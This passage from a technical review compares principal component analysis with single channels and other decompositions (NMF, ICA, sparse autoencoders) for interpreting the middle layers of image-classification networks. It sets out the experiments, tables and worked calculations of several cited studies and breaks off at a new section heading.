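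The team fitted directions separately for each of 50 ImageNet classes, using 10,000 activation vectors per class. To compare methods, they kept only one direction, made a heatmap of the pixels relevant to it, and erased parts of the image in order of relevance. If the heatmap marks the pixels the network uses, the logit should fall quickly. The table gives the area under the logit curve, so lower is better. The two VGG16 networks have the same design but different weights, and NFNet-F0 is a newer convolutional network.

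| What they kept | VGG16, first version | VGG16, second version | NFNet-F0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.22 | 5.46 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 6.81 | 4.55 |
| First component of PCA | 7.92 | 6.45 | 6.64 |
| First component of PRCA | 5.36 | 4.91 | 3.84 |
| Whole layer | 5.97 | 4.98 | 3.75 |

In conv4_3, a fairly late middle layer of VGG16, the first PCA component did better than a random direction but clearly worse than PRCA. In NFNet-F0, it did worse than a random direction. These results are some of the most direct evidence that the direction with the largest activations in a middle layer can be a poor guide to what the network uses.

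This test does not establish whether the network uses the components in the earlier sections, because the team left the data uncentred, so their first component probably resembles the average patch of the class. The test also relies on a direction's heatmap and does not measure the effect of removing the direction from the layer.

A related method in the same paper comes closer to an intervention. It splits conv4_3 into four subspaces that contain different kinds of evidence for a class. For "carton", one subspace picked out Chinese watermarks, which are common in that class's training photographs. The team added such watermarks to a quarter of the test photographs of similar objects, such as crates and envelopes. As expected from this interpretation, accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%, and subtracting the watermark subspace's excess contribution from the "carton" logit recovered 3.6 percentage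 points.

### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports the most extensive test of named principal components. It examines the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. The aim was to find objects that the network had wrongly learned to treat as evidence for a class, such as bird feeders for "hummingbird".

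Only one linear step follows this layer, which makes a component's effect exactly calculable. They multiplied each of the 2,048 activations by its weight in the logit of class k, so that the logit is the sum of the resulting vector ψ plus a constant. They then ran PCA on these vectors for the training images of that class. The contribution of component l to the logit is

αₗ = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (score on vₗ)

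and the contributions of all components, plus a constant, add up to the logit. The sum in the first bracket can be zero. For the output A − B, ψ is (A, −B), and its largest component is (1, −1)/√2, whose entries cancel out. Weighting the activations doesn't guarantee that a high-variance component matters, but the formula reveals it if it doesn't.

For each class, the team made a synthetic image for each of the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. For each of these components, one person looked at the synthetic image, the five training images with the highest αₗ, and heatmaps for all six, which took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the choices, 322 components in 233 classes remained for which the pictures mainly showed something other than the class object.

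They then tested the names on photographs that contained the named object but not the class object. To find these, they sorted 9 million photographs from OpenImages by αₗ and searched among the highest-ranked. All four classifiers they tried, three of them ordinary networks without the special training, labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them and were still labelled as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

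For a larger test, they collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 components. They measured how well a network's confidence in the class separated these photographs from real examples of the class, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The original network scored only 0.63. Removing each named component's positive contribution from the logit raised the score to 0.76, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. Corresponding directions in other networks gave smaller improvements, such as from 0.803 to 0.819 in ConvNeXt-L.

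A photograph entered the collection only if at least two of the four classifiers had already made the mistake, so these figures don't measure how often a bird feeder alone leads to "hummingbird". The components were also the ones with the most striking effects among 128 candidates. But the photographs are real, the mistakes occur in networks that played no part in finding the components, and removing the components reduces the mistakes.

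Several nonlinear layers lie between a conv3 component and the logits, so no formula gives the component's exact contribution. The test with photographs still works if ablation replaces the formula. For a component named "fine texture", a researcher could collect close-ups of carpets and gravel that the network mistakes for doormats, remove the component at every position, and check whether the "doormat" score falls further than it does after removing other directions of equal variance. The researcher should also include a random sample of such close-ups to measure how often the network makes this mistake.

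## Principal components compared with single channels

Ablation can show that a principal component matters, but not whether it is a better thing to study than a single channel. Dey and colleagues (2025) compared the two in every layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They wanted explanations to be complete, meaning that they accurately reflect what the network computes, and interpretable, meaning that people can understand them. A layer's equation, for example, is complete, but most people would not understand what the layer does from reading it.

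They used two measures of completeness and one of interpretability, and concluded that the most important components were more complete and more interpretable than the most important neurons. Here "neuron" means a channel in convolutional layers and a single unit in fully connected layers, and "important" means having high variance.

### Explained variance

The first measure is the number of components or neurons needed to reach a given share of the layer's total variance, taking those with the highest variance first. In fc1, the first fully connected layer, reaching 80% takes 42 components or 2,782 of the 4,096 neurons. At two minutes each, the components would take about an hour and a half to interpret and the neurons 93 hours.

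This layer (fc6 in the earlier sections) describes the whole image with one vector, so the ratio doesn't apply to conv3. The project page plots the same curves for conv1 to conv5, with the counts for 80% and 99% marked, but its text gives only fc1 as an example. Since that example was chosen for a summary, it may be one of the more striking ones.

The top principal components always capture at least as much variance as the same number of single channels, because PCA finds the directions of greatest variance. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it depends on how strongly the channels are correlated.

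It doesn't take much correlation to produce a large gap. Suppose all 384 channels of conv3 have variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they all respond a little more to high contrast. The first component then has a variance of

1 + 383 × 0.1 = 39.3

This is 10% of the total, or as much as 39 channels. An untrained network could show a similar gap, since random filters also respond to contrast.

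The measure also underestimates single channels, because it counts only each channel's own variance, and knowing one channel helps to predict the others. In the earlier two-channel example, A and B each have variance 5 and their covariance is 3, so A holds 50% of the variance and the first component 80%. But the best linear prediction of B from A captures 3²/5 = 1.8 of B's variance, so knowing A accounts for 6.8 out of 10, or 68%. The first component stays at 80%, because its scores are uncorrelated with those of the other component, and the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 12. By this standard, far fewer than 2,782 neurons would probably be enough for fc1.

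The number of components also does not equal the number of properties a layer represents. When a curve rotates, only its orientation changes, but the layer's activations trace a loop that takes at least two components to describe. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) mentions research that compared the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance with estimates from nonlinear methods, which can follow such curved shapes.

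### Accuracy as directions are removed

For the second measure, Dey and colleagues progressively removed directions from a layer and recorded the network's accuracy on ImageNet validation images. They started with the directions of highest variance, then repeated the test in reverse order. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

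This is stronger evidence than the explained variance, because the later layers could have turned out not to depend on the high-variance components, just as the output A − B doesn't depend on the first component in the two-channel example. However, the test removes components cumulatively, so it doesn't show that any particular one matters.

The comparison also removes equal numbers of directions rather than equal amounts of variance. In fc1, the first 42 components hold 80% of the variance, while the 42 highest-variance neurons hold at most about 38%. This limit follows from the published count of 2,782 neurons needed to reach 80%. The remaining 1,314 neurons share 20% of the variance, an average of 0.0152% each. The 2,740 neurons ranked from 43 to 2,782 must each have at least that much, or 41.7% together, which leaves at most 38.3% for the top 42. Removing 42 components is therefore a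 much larger edit than removing 42 neurons. Plotting accuracy against the share of variance removed would be fairer.

Redundant channels could also explain part of the difference. Suppose ten channels carry the same fur signal and a later layer adds them up. Removing one channel lowers the sum by only 10%, but removing the first component, which weights all ten equally, removes the whole signal. This fits Dey and colleagues' argument that neurons are a poor basis because the network spreads its representations over many of them.

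But the ten channels could also detect ten different textures that all become stronger in sharp photographs. The first component would then measure sharpness, and removing it could again do more damage than removing any one channel. Ablation doesn't show whether a direction shared by many channels represents one concept or several that tend to occur together.

Ranking by variance also favours PCA because PCA maximises variance. A stricter comparison would use the neurons whose individual removal does the most damage, which are not necessarily those with the highest variance.

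### Ordered and shuffled rows

To measure interpretability, Dey and colleagues showed 22 people two versions of the same row of nearest-patch pictures, one in the correct order and one shuffled. Participants had to pick the row that changed coherently from left to right, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

On average, people did better with components than with neurons in every layer. The advantage was largest in conv2, fc1 and fc2, and smaller in conv3, conv4 and conv5.

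The task does not confirm any particular name, and it also favours gradual properties over detectors. The row for a channel that responds only to printed text might have 28 unrelated pictures followed by four with letters in them. Such a channel is easy to name, but its row shows hardly any transition.

A more serious problem is that the pictures themselves may have favoured components. As explained earlier, choosing patches by their total distance from a target point can return the same bland patches all along the row if a direction has little variance. In fc1, the first 42 components have an average of 1.9% of the variance each, while the top 2,782 neurons have 0.029%. The squared distance from the mean to a target two standard deviations away, as a share of the layer's total variance, is

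component: 4 × 1.9% = 7.6%

neuron: 4 × 0.029% = 0.12%

The rest of a typical activation vector contributes close to 100% in both cases. The problem is therefore far worse for neurons, and a row of nearly identical pictures looks much the same when shuffled. The actual rows ran from the lowest to the highest observed value, so they extended beyond two standard deviations. This would reduce the problem but probably not remove it.

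If so, the user study partly measured variance again. A researcher could check this by comparing each channel with a component of similar variance, or by choosing the pictures only from patches with the right score.

It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond AlexNet. The user study covered only AlexNet, and the interactive demonstration includes components of newer networks but shows neurons only for AlexNet. The abstract sensibly limits the recommendation to "networks like AlexNet". Some of the evidence predates the 2025 publication, since the thesis *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization* (Dey, 2021) already compared components and neurons in AlexNet.

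### Rotating conv5

The best-known evidence in favour of channels comes from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, by Zhou, Bau and colleagues. They investigated whether channels are easier to interpret than other directions in the activation space. Some earlier research had reported no difference between individual units and random combinations of them.

They named the channels with Network Dissection, using the Broden labels and a minimum overlap of 4%. Most of Broden's 1,197 labels are for objects, scenes and parts of objects, with only 47 for textures and 11 for colours. Each channel received only its best label, and the layer's score was the number of different labels, so five channels labelled "dog" counted once.

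The main experiment used the 256 channels of conv5 in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Zhou and colleagues drew a random rotation matrix Q, multiplied every activation vector by it, and scored the 256 new axes in the same way. The number of different labels fell by 80%. They also applied partial rotations Q^α, with α between 0 and 1, and the number of labels fell as α rose.

Later layers can undo such a rotation exactly. Replacing g, the part of the network after conv5, with g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) leaves every output unchanged. The team also froze the layers up to pool5 and retrained the layers above them. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it. A network can evidently use the rotated activations almost as well, although people find the individual axes much harder to interpret.

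They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on a larger set of scenes and the other on ImageNet. The number of labels fell in both. It fell further in the scene network, which started with more labels and so could lose more.

These results are convincing as a comparison with random directions. In a 256-dimensional space, a random axis gives each channel a typical weight of 1/16, so even a channel that detects dogs perfectly contributes only 1/256 of its variance to the axis. The rest of the axis's variance comes from the other 255 channels, which mostly respond to other things.

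The 4% threshold also makes the fall more impressive. Imagine several concepts that each cover 1% of the labelled area, and an axis whose most active 0.5% of positions is divided equally among them. With eight concepts, the overlap with each is

0.0625 / (1 + 0.5 − 0.0625) = 4.3%

and the axis still counts as a detector. With nine it falls to 3.8%, and the axis fails. An axis has to mix a lot of things before it loses its label.

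#### The evidence from conv3

The rotation experiment covers only conv5, but Zhou and colleagues also asked people to evaluate names for the channels of other AlexNet layers. Raters first wrote short descriptions based on each channel's top patches, and others judged whether the descriptions were valid. For the channels that passed, people then voted on whether the human description, or the label from Network Dissection, fitted most of the patches:

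| Layer | Channels with a valid description | Votes for human descriptions | Votes for Network Dissection labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Raters accepted a description for almost two thirds of the channels in conv3. That is a respectable result for single channels in a middle layer, but the raters saw only the top patches, so they couldn't notice if a description failed at lower activations.

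The automatic labels were much less convincing in conv3 than in conv5, and only 42% of the votes on conv3 texture labels were positive. In one conv4 channel of the scene network, people saw "horizontal lines" where Network Dissection assigned the label "crosswalk". Repeating the rotation in conv3 would be useful, but counting labels would be a less reliable measure there.

### How both results can hold

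The two studies don't contradict each other, because Zhou and colleagues compared channels with random directions, and principal components are not random.

The measures could also disagree about the same directions. Suppose channel A responds most strongly to dogs and channel B to cats, but both respond somewhat to any fur. The two components are then roughly A plus B and A minus B. A row along A plus B runs from smooth surfaces through fur to whole furry animals, so people can easily put its images in order. A row along A minus B runs from cats to dogs, which is also a clear change.

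Network Dissection, however, looks only at the most active 0.5% of positions. For A minus B, these all show dogs. For A plus B, they might be 60% dogs and 40% cats. If dogs cover 1% of the labelled area, the overlap with "dog" is

0.3 / (1 + 0.5 − 0.3) = 25%

which is far above the threshold. Both components are therefore labelled "dog", and the count is one, while the original channels would get two labels, "dog" and "cat". The components have lost half the labels, but their rows are as easy to order as before.

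Scoring both poles of each component would recover "cat" from the negative pole of A minus B. It would also give every component two chances to match a label, so a fair comparison would have to score both poles of each channel too, using its values from before the ReLU.

### An experiment that would decide

The obvious first step is to run Network Dissection on principal components, much as Dey and colleagues proposed in 2020. A decisive experiment, though, would need to give several sets of directions from the same layer the same tests:

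| Directions | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Channels | The usual basis |
| Components with about the same variance as the channels | Remove PCA's advantage in variance |
| The first 50 components | The ones that a researcher would normally study |
| The first 50 components, randomly rotated among themselves | Keep the total variance but scramble the individual components |
| A random rotation of the whole layer | The baseline from Network Dissection |

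The scrambled components, a control that neither study included, are the most useful addition. If people can interpret them as easily as the original components, the 50-dimensional space is worth studying but its individual components have no special meaning.

Each direction would then be tested in two ways. The first test would measure its overlap with labelled concepts, using more labels for textures and simple shapes than Broden has. The second would be the earlier prediction test, in which people who know only a direction's name choose which of two new patches scores higher on it.

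If channels do better on labels and components do better on predictions, the best basis depends on whether a researcher wants to find detectors or describe how patches vary. If components do better only when they have more variance, their apparent advantage in interpretability comes largely from how researchers chose them.

Adding directions fitted to known concepts would help this comparison. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (2018) divides a layer's activations into contributions from named concepts and an uninterpreted remainder. If a fitted "fur" direction matches fur far better than any channel or component does, neither basis isolates fur well.

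Testing hundreds of directions with people is expensive. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes an automatic index of interpretability and checks it against people's ability to pick a strongly activating image. An index like this could screen the directions, but it would need to be checked again on components because it was designed for neurons.

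### A recent test with other directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues used a design close to this one in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised 2026). They compared channels with directions from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates activations as sums of parts with no negative weights. They recruited 481 people and tested 80 channels from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16, spread over many layers.

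They adapted Borowski and colleagues' task, using nine real images from each end of a direction's range. Participants chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones. This measures whether the top images have something recognisable in common. Naming a pole is closer to this task than to putting a row in order.

In the first experiment, people could sometimes choose correctly without finding the pattern. If one group contained only monkeys, for example, they could simply rule out the new image of a monkey. Colin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with weakly activating images from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones:

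| Experiment | Channels | NMF directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The NMF directions did better each time, and their lead in ResNet-50 nearly doubled when the categories were similar. But when the team inspected the images, they found that this control had only partly solved the problem.

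The study also checked whether the NMF directions, though easier to recognise, were less relevant to the network. Estimates of the output's sensitivity to each direction showed no significant difference between NMF directions and channels in ResNet-50, and slightly greater sensitivity to the NMF directions in VGG16.

The most relevant result for middle layers is that accuracy with NMF directions increased with depth (correlations of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16), while accuracy with channels showed no significant trend after correction for multiple tests. The averages in the table therefore probably overstate the advantage of NMF directions in the earlier layers.

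The way Colin and colleagues chose the NMF directions may also have helped. For each channel, they took the 300 images that activated it most, fitted ten directions to the layer's activations for those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. They then ranked 2,900 images along it, of which 2,500 were the channel's own most activating images. The top images for an NMF direction therefore probably had two things in common, since they activated both the direction and the original channel. PCA is normally fitted to a whole layer, and Colin and colleagues say that directions fitted this way still need testing.

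The study shows that a combination of channels can be easier to recognise than a single channel, but it doesn't show that a principal component would be. Unlike NMF directions, principal components can have negative loadings and must be perpendicular to each other.

It also gives a reason to expect different results from different networks. Colin and colleagues measured how concentrated each NMF direction was on a few channels, using

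(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where p is the number of channels, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's weights, and ‖d‖₂ is its length. The result is 1 if all the weight is on one channel and 0 if it is spread evenly over all of them. The average was 0.45 for VGG16 and 0.40 for ResNet-50. In a layer with 512 channels, these values correspond to equal weights on about 166 and 195 channels. The difference is modest, but it suggests that single channels are a somewhat worse basis in ResNet-50.

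Batch normalisation may be part of the reason. It rescales each channel during training, and ResNet-50 uses it throughout. When Zhou and colleagues added it to their AlexNet, accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of labels matched by conv5 fell considerably. They suspect that batch normalisation helps the network rotate its axes during training. If they are right, principal components could have a larger advantage over channels in ResNet-50 than in AlexNet, although rotating the axes would not make the components themselves easier to interpret.

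## Principal components compared with other decompositions

Channels and principal components are both sets of perpendicular directions. A network's features need not be perpendicular, and several other methods don't require the directions they find to be. Some of these methods have outperformed PCA in tests, although most of those tests used the first or last layers of a network.

### Two features at an angle

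Suppose a layer with two channels represents fur along the direction (1, 0) and stripes along (0.8, 0.6), 37 degrees away. The amounts of fur and stripes in a patch are independent, and each has a variance of 1. If a and b are these amounts, measured from their averages, a patch's deviation from the mean is

x − μ = a (1, 0) + b (0.8, 0.6)

The covariance matrix has rows (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36). Its eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two feature directions, scaled to length 1:

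v₁ = (0.95, 0.32), with variance 1.8

v₂ = (0.32, −0.95), with variance 0.2

The first component holds 90% of the variance and the second 10%, but neither is a feature. A patch's scores are

t₁ = 0.95 (a + b)

t₂ = 0.32 (a − b)

The first component measures fur and stripes together, and the second measures the difference between them. Pictures ordered by their second-component scores would run from striped patches to furry ones, and the label "stripes versus fur" would predict those scores very well. However, fur and stripes are not opposites in the layer. A patch of a tiger's flank can have a lot of both, and it would then score about zero on the second component, like an average patch.

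Ablation would also give odd results. A patch with one extra unit of fur and an average amount of stripes deviates from the mean by (1, 0). Removing the second component leaves (0.9, 0.3), which is half a unit of fur plus half a unit of stripes. If the "zebra" logit then rises, it is because the edit added stripes to a patch that had only an average amount.

The problem shrinks but doesn't go away if one feature varies much more than the other. If fur has a variance of 4 instead of 1, the first component lies only 6 degrees from fur. The second must be perpendicular to the first, so it is still 59 degrees from stripes.

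PCA can't do better because it uses only the covariance matrix. Two independent features along v₁ and v₂, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, would produce the same matrix, and the components would then match those features exactly. A plot of the two scores can often distinguish these cases. If most patches contain neither fur nor stripes, the patches with just one of them form two arms, one 18 degrees to each side of the first component's axis. If the features lie along the components, the arms follow the axes.

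### More features than channels

Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has channels, so the features can't all be perpendicular. Conv3 has 384 channels, which allow at most 384 perpendicular directions and therefore at most 384 principal components. If it represented 1,000 features, at least 616 of them would have no component of their own.

The smallest example has three features in two channels, 120 degrees apart:

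f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Some entries are negative, so these are values before the ReLU. If every patch contains exactly one of the features, and each feature appears equally often and equally strongly, the variance is the same in all directions. PCA then returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular directions that would change with the next sample.

A later layer could still separate the features. If a patch contains f₁ at strength 1, the dot products of its activation vector with f₁, f₂ and f₃ are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zeros. If f₁ and f₂ occur together, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the next layer would represent both at half their strength. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

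### What the other methods optimise

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, treat PCA and three of its rivals as versions of one problem. Each method approximates a table of activations A, with one row per activation vector, by a product:

A ≈ U Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions, and each row of U gives the amount of each direction in one activation vector. All four methods minimise the squared error of this approximation but restrict U and V differently. The table also includes two methods that fit this scheme less neatly: independent component analysis and the singular vectors of the layer's weights.

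| Method | Restriction or aim | What the directions can look like | What to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular directions | Two poles, mixed signs | How many to keep |
| K-means clustering | One direction per activation vector | Averages of similar vectors | Number of clusters, starting points |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers | One pole, parts that add up | Number of parts, starting values |
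| Sparse autoencoder | Few directions active at once | One pole, any angle, more directions than channels | Number of directions, sparsity, training settings |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent scores | Two poles, any angle | Number of components, measure of independence |
| Singular vectors of the weights | Strongest amplification by the layer | Two poles, perpendicular | How to arrange the filters in a matrix |

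#### Independent component analysis

ICA assumes that each activation vector is a weighted sum of independent quantities. It usually starts with PCA and divides each score by its standard deviation. In the example with fur and stripes, this gives

t₁/√1.8 = (a + b)/√2

t₂/√0.2 = (a − b)/√2

The two features are now perpendicular, and a rotation by 45 degrees would recover a and b. After the rescaling, the variance is the same in every direction, so ICA finds this rotation from the shape of the distribution instead. One measure of shape is excess kurtosis, which is high when rare, large values contribute much of the variance and is zero for a normal distribution. If a and b each have an excess kurtosis of 6, the mixture (a + b)/√2 has only 3, so rotating the axes to maximise kurtosis recovers fur and stripes. If both amounts were normally distributed, every rotation would give the same distribution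 and ICA would fail too.

Each independent component has two directions, one for changing it and one for measuring it, whereas PCA uses the same direction for both. Adding fur moves the activation vector along (1, 0), but the dot product of (1, 0) with the deviation from the mean is a + 0.8b, where a is the amount of fur and b the amount of stripes. Measuring fur alone requires the dot product with (1, −1.33), which is perpendicular to the stripes direction. A row of pictures should therefore be made with the first direction, and scores and score maps with the second.

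Classical ICA can't return more components than there are channels, so it can separate features at an angle but can't fully undo superposition.

#### Non-negative matrix factorisation

NMF doesn't subtract the mean and allows no negative loadings or scores, so it needs activations from after the ReLU. It represents each patch as a sum of parts, and a score of zero means that the part is absent. This removes the ambiguity of the negative pole, since a grass direction has no negative end that could represent sky.

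The parts are not always unique. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) characterises each method with non-negative scores by the cone of activation vectors that its directions can produce. If a and b are never negative and we measure them from zero, the cone in the two-channel example is the 37-degree wedge between fur and stripes. The channels (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a wider wedge and also rebuild every vector exactly without negative numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that NMF has a unique solution if each feature has a nearly pure example. But this layer could contain pure patches of both kinds and still have several solutions, so uniqueness must require further conditions.

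Adding one more part to NMF can also change all the others, whereas PCA keeps its existing components and adds a new one. For values before the ReLU, a variant called semi-NMF allows negative loadings but keeps the scores non-negative.

#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few active features. It computes the features z from an activation vector x, and then a reconstruction x̂ from the features:

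z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D z + b

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which pushes most of the features to zero. The columns of D are the feature directions, and they usually have a fixed length of 1. Without this limit, making z tiny and D huge would nearly eliminate the penalty. The k-sparse autoencoder, a variant, keeps only the k largest features for each vector.

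The method suits superposition because z can have more entries than the layer has channels. In the example of three features in two channels, an autoencoder with three features can rebuild every patch exactly from one active feature, whereas PCA finds only arbitrary axes.

Sparse autoencoders need more tuning than PCA, ICA or NMF. In its comparison of explanation methods, *ConSim* (2025) varied only the number of components for those three and left the other scikit-learn settings at their defaults, while the sparse autoencoder needed 100,000 training steps and its own learning rate. Barez and colleagues list further problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change with the random starting weights.

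#### Singular vectors of the weights

The last method looks at the layer's filters instead of its activations. One way to apply it to conv3 is to write each of the 384 filters as a row of 2,304 weights and factorise the resulting matrix:

W = P Σ Qᵀ

Each column of Q is an input pattern, and the matching column of P is the direction in activation space that this pattern produces. The matching singular value on the diagonal of Σ measures how strongly the pattern is amplified.

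These directions are closely related to principal components. If S_in is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, the covariance matrix of its activations before the ReLU is

S = W S_in Wᵀ

If the inputs had a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations, the covariance of the layer's outputs would equal P Σ² Pᵀ, where P contains the left singular vectors of the weight matrix and Σ its singular values. The columns of P would then be the principal components. PCA and singular value decomposition of the weights therefore differ only because real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the layer amplifies one input pattern by 3 and another by 1, and their variances in photographs are 1 and 16. If the patterns are uncorrelated, their output variances are 9 and 16, so PCA ranks the second pattern first even though its singular value is smaller.

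You can't determine from the weights alone which patterns occur in photographs, so a high-ranking singular vector may describe a pattern that rarely appears in the layer's input. However, the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of images.

### A test with known answers

In a 2020 paper, Dey and colleagues compared PCA, ICA, NMF and locally linear embedding, a method that places activation vectors on a low-dimensional map while preserving how each relates to its neighbours. They needed a layer whose properties they knew in advance, so they built one from Gabor filters, which are patches of stripes that fade towards the edges. Trained networks and the human visual system both contain similar filters.

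The bank had 28 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, the same number and size as the Gabor filters in the first layer of InceptionV1. They differed in three properties:

- frequency, from 0.2 to 0.3 cycles per pixel
- angle, over a range of 90 degrees
- phase, over a range of 180 degrees, which determines where the light and dark stripes lie.

The team ran each method with three and with six components, and the number made no difference:

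| Property | PCA | ICA | NMF | Locally linear embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | found | found | missed | missed |
| Angle | missed | found | missed | missed |
| Phase | found | found | missed | missed |

They then compared PCA and ICA on the first two layers of InceptionV1, with 16 components each. From an earlier catalogue of the channels they expected seven properties:

| Expected property | PCA, layer 1 | ICA, layer 1 | PCA, layer 2 | ICA, layer 2 |
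|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge frequency | missed | found | found | found |
| Edge angle | found | found | found | found |
| Edge phase | found | found | found | found |
| Green–purple contrast | found | found | found | found |
| Orange–blue contrast | found | found | found | found |
| Green–red contrast | missed | found | missed | found |
| Blue–red contrast | found | found | found | found |

ICA found everything in both tests, but the evidence is weaker than the tables suggest. There was only one artificial bank, and Dey and colleagues judged the matches themselves, so the risk of confirmation bias described earlier applies to both tests.

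The team used scikit-learn, whose ICA function by default first projects the data onto as many principal components as the researcher requests. If the team kept this default, ICA with 16 components searched the same 16-dimensional space as PCA with 16 components. That space then contained the frequency and green–red contrast that PCA missed in the first layer, but they were spread over several principal components instead of matching individual ones. The same would be true of the missing angle in the Gabor bank.

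The colours also fit this explanation. A contrast between two colours is a difference in their red, green and blue values, so filters of a given shape can measure only three independent contrasts. Four contrasts can't all be perpendicular in a three-dimensional space, and PCA found three of the four in both layers. The ReLU loosens this limit by sending opposite contrasts to different channels, so the match may be a coincidence.

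NMF's poor result may come from how the pictures were made. Dey and colleagues suggest that the ban on negative numbers could explain the lack of variation along the NMF rows, but they optimised each picture for cosine similarity, which ignores length. If they moved along one NMF direction and kept the other scores at zero, all the target points were multiples of the same vector. The same image would then satisfy the objective for every point in the row, even if NMF had found the right properties.

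### NMF and PCA in the last layers

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) compared NMF with PCA and K-means clustering on the last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 and Inception-V3. They fitted the directions separately for each class. NMF did much better when people had to recognise parts of objects.

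They first measured fidelity by replacing a layer's activations with reconstructions from 5 to 50 directions and checking how closely the network's output matched the original. PCA did best, as expected from its small reconstruction error. NMF came close, and clustering did worst.

The second measure was a study with 157 people. Each question showed an image with one region highlighted and five sets of example images, each for a different direction of the same class. Participants had to choose the set that matched the highlighted region, so random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

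| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three cases. In the first, people who saw principal components were right about half as often as those who saw NMF directions, yet both groups reported the same confidence, about 78%. Confidence in a name is therefore weak evidence that the name is right, which is a risk for anyone who names components alone.

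Part of the gap may come from how Zhang and colleagues displayed the directions. They showed only images with high scores, which leaves out one pole of each principal component. They also rescaled each score map to run from 0 to 1 and highlighted everything above 0.5. If a principal component's scores in an image run from −6 to 6, the cut-off is zero, and the highlight covers every position with an above-average score. If an NMF direction's scores run from 0 to 6, the highlight covers only positions that score above 3. The rescaling alone would then make the PCA regions larger and vaguer.

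Fel and colleagues compared the same three methods by calculation, in the penultimate layers of three networks. They used ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Measure | PCA | NMF | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Scores equal to zero | 0% | 44% | 95% |
| Change between subsets of images (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
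| Distance of reconstructions from real activations (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats a comparison from earlier work and its conclusion that NMF is preferable as a compromise. NMF reconstructs the activations almost as well as PCA, uses fewer directions at once, and never produces negative values, which can't occur after a ReLU. The earlier work also calls PCA highly unstable.

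The small subsets may explain part of the instability. Each had only 1,000 images, while this layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels. With one activation vector per image, that is too few to determine most of the components. The comparison also favours methods whose directions have no negative entries. Two random directions with 2,048 entries of mixed sign have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. If we make all the entries positive, the similarity rises to about 0.64 for normally distributed values. NMF directions and cluster averages would therefore look fairly similar across subsets even if they had little in common. And if the matching didn't ignore signs, a component that only changed sign counted as a large change.

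Both studies fitted PCA to one class at a time. Fel and colleagues point out that if a dog's head appears equally strongly in every image of a class, PCA will miss it because it adds no variance, even though it is probably the best evidence for the class. In a sample from all classes, the head appears in only some images, so PCA can find it. The components in most of the earlier sections come from such mixed samples.

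The advantage of NMF may also be smaller in the middle of a network. Colin and colleagues found that people recognised NMF directions more easily in deeper layers. Fel and colleagues repeated their measurements after each of four blocks of ResNet-50, and the results for NMF, PCA and clustering were generally best after the last block.

### Results closer to the middle

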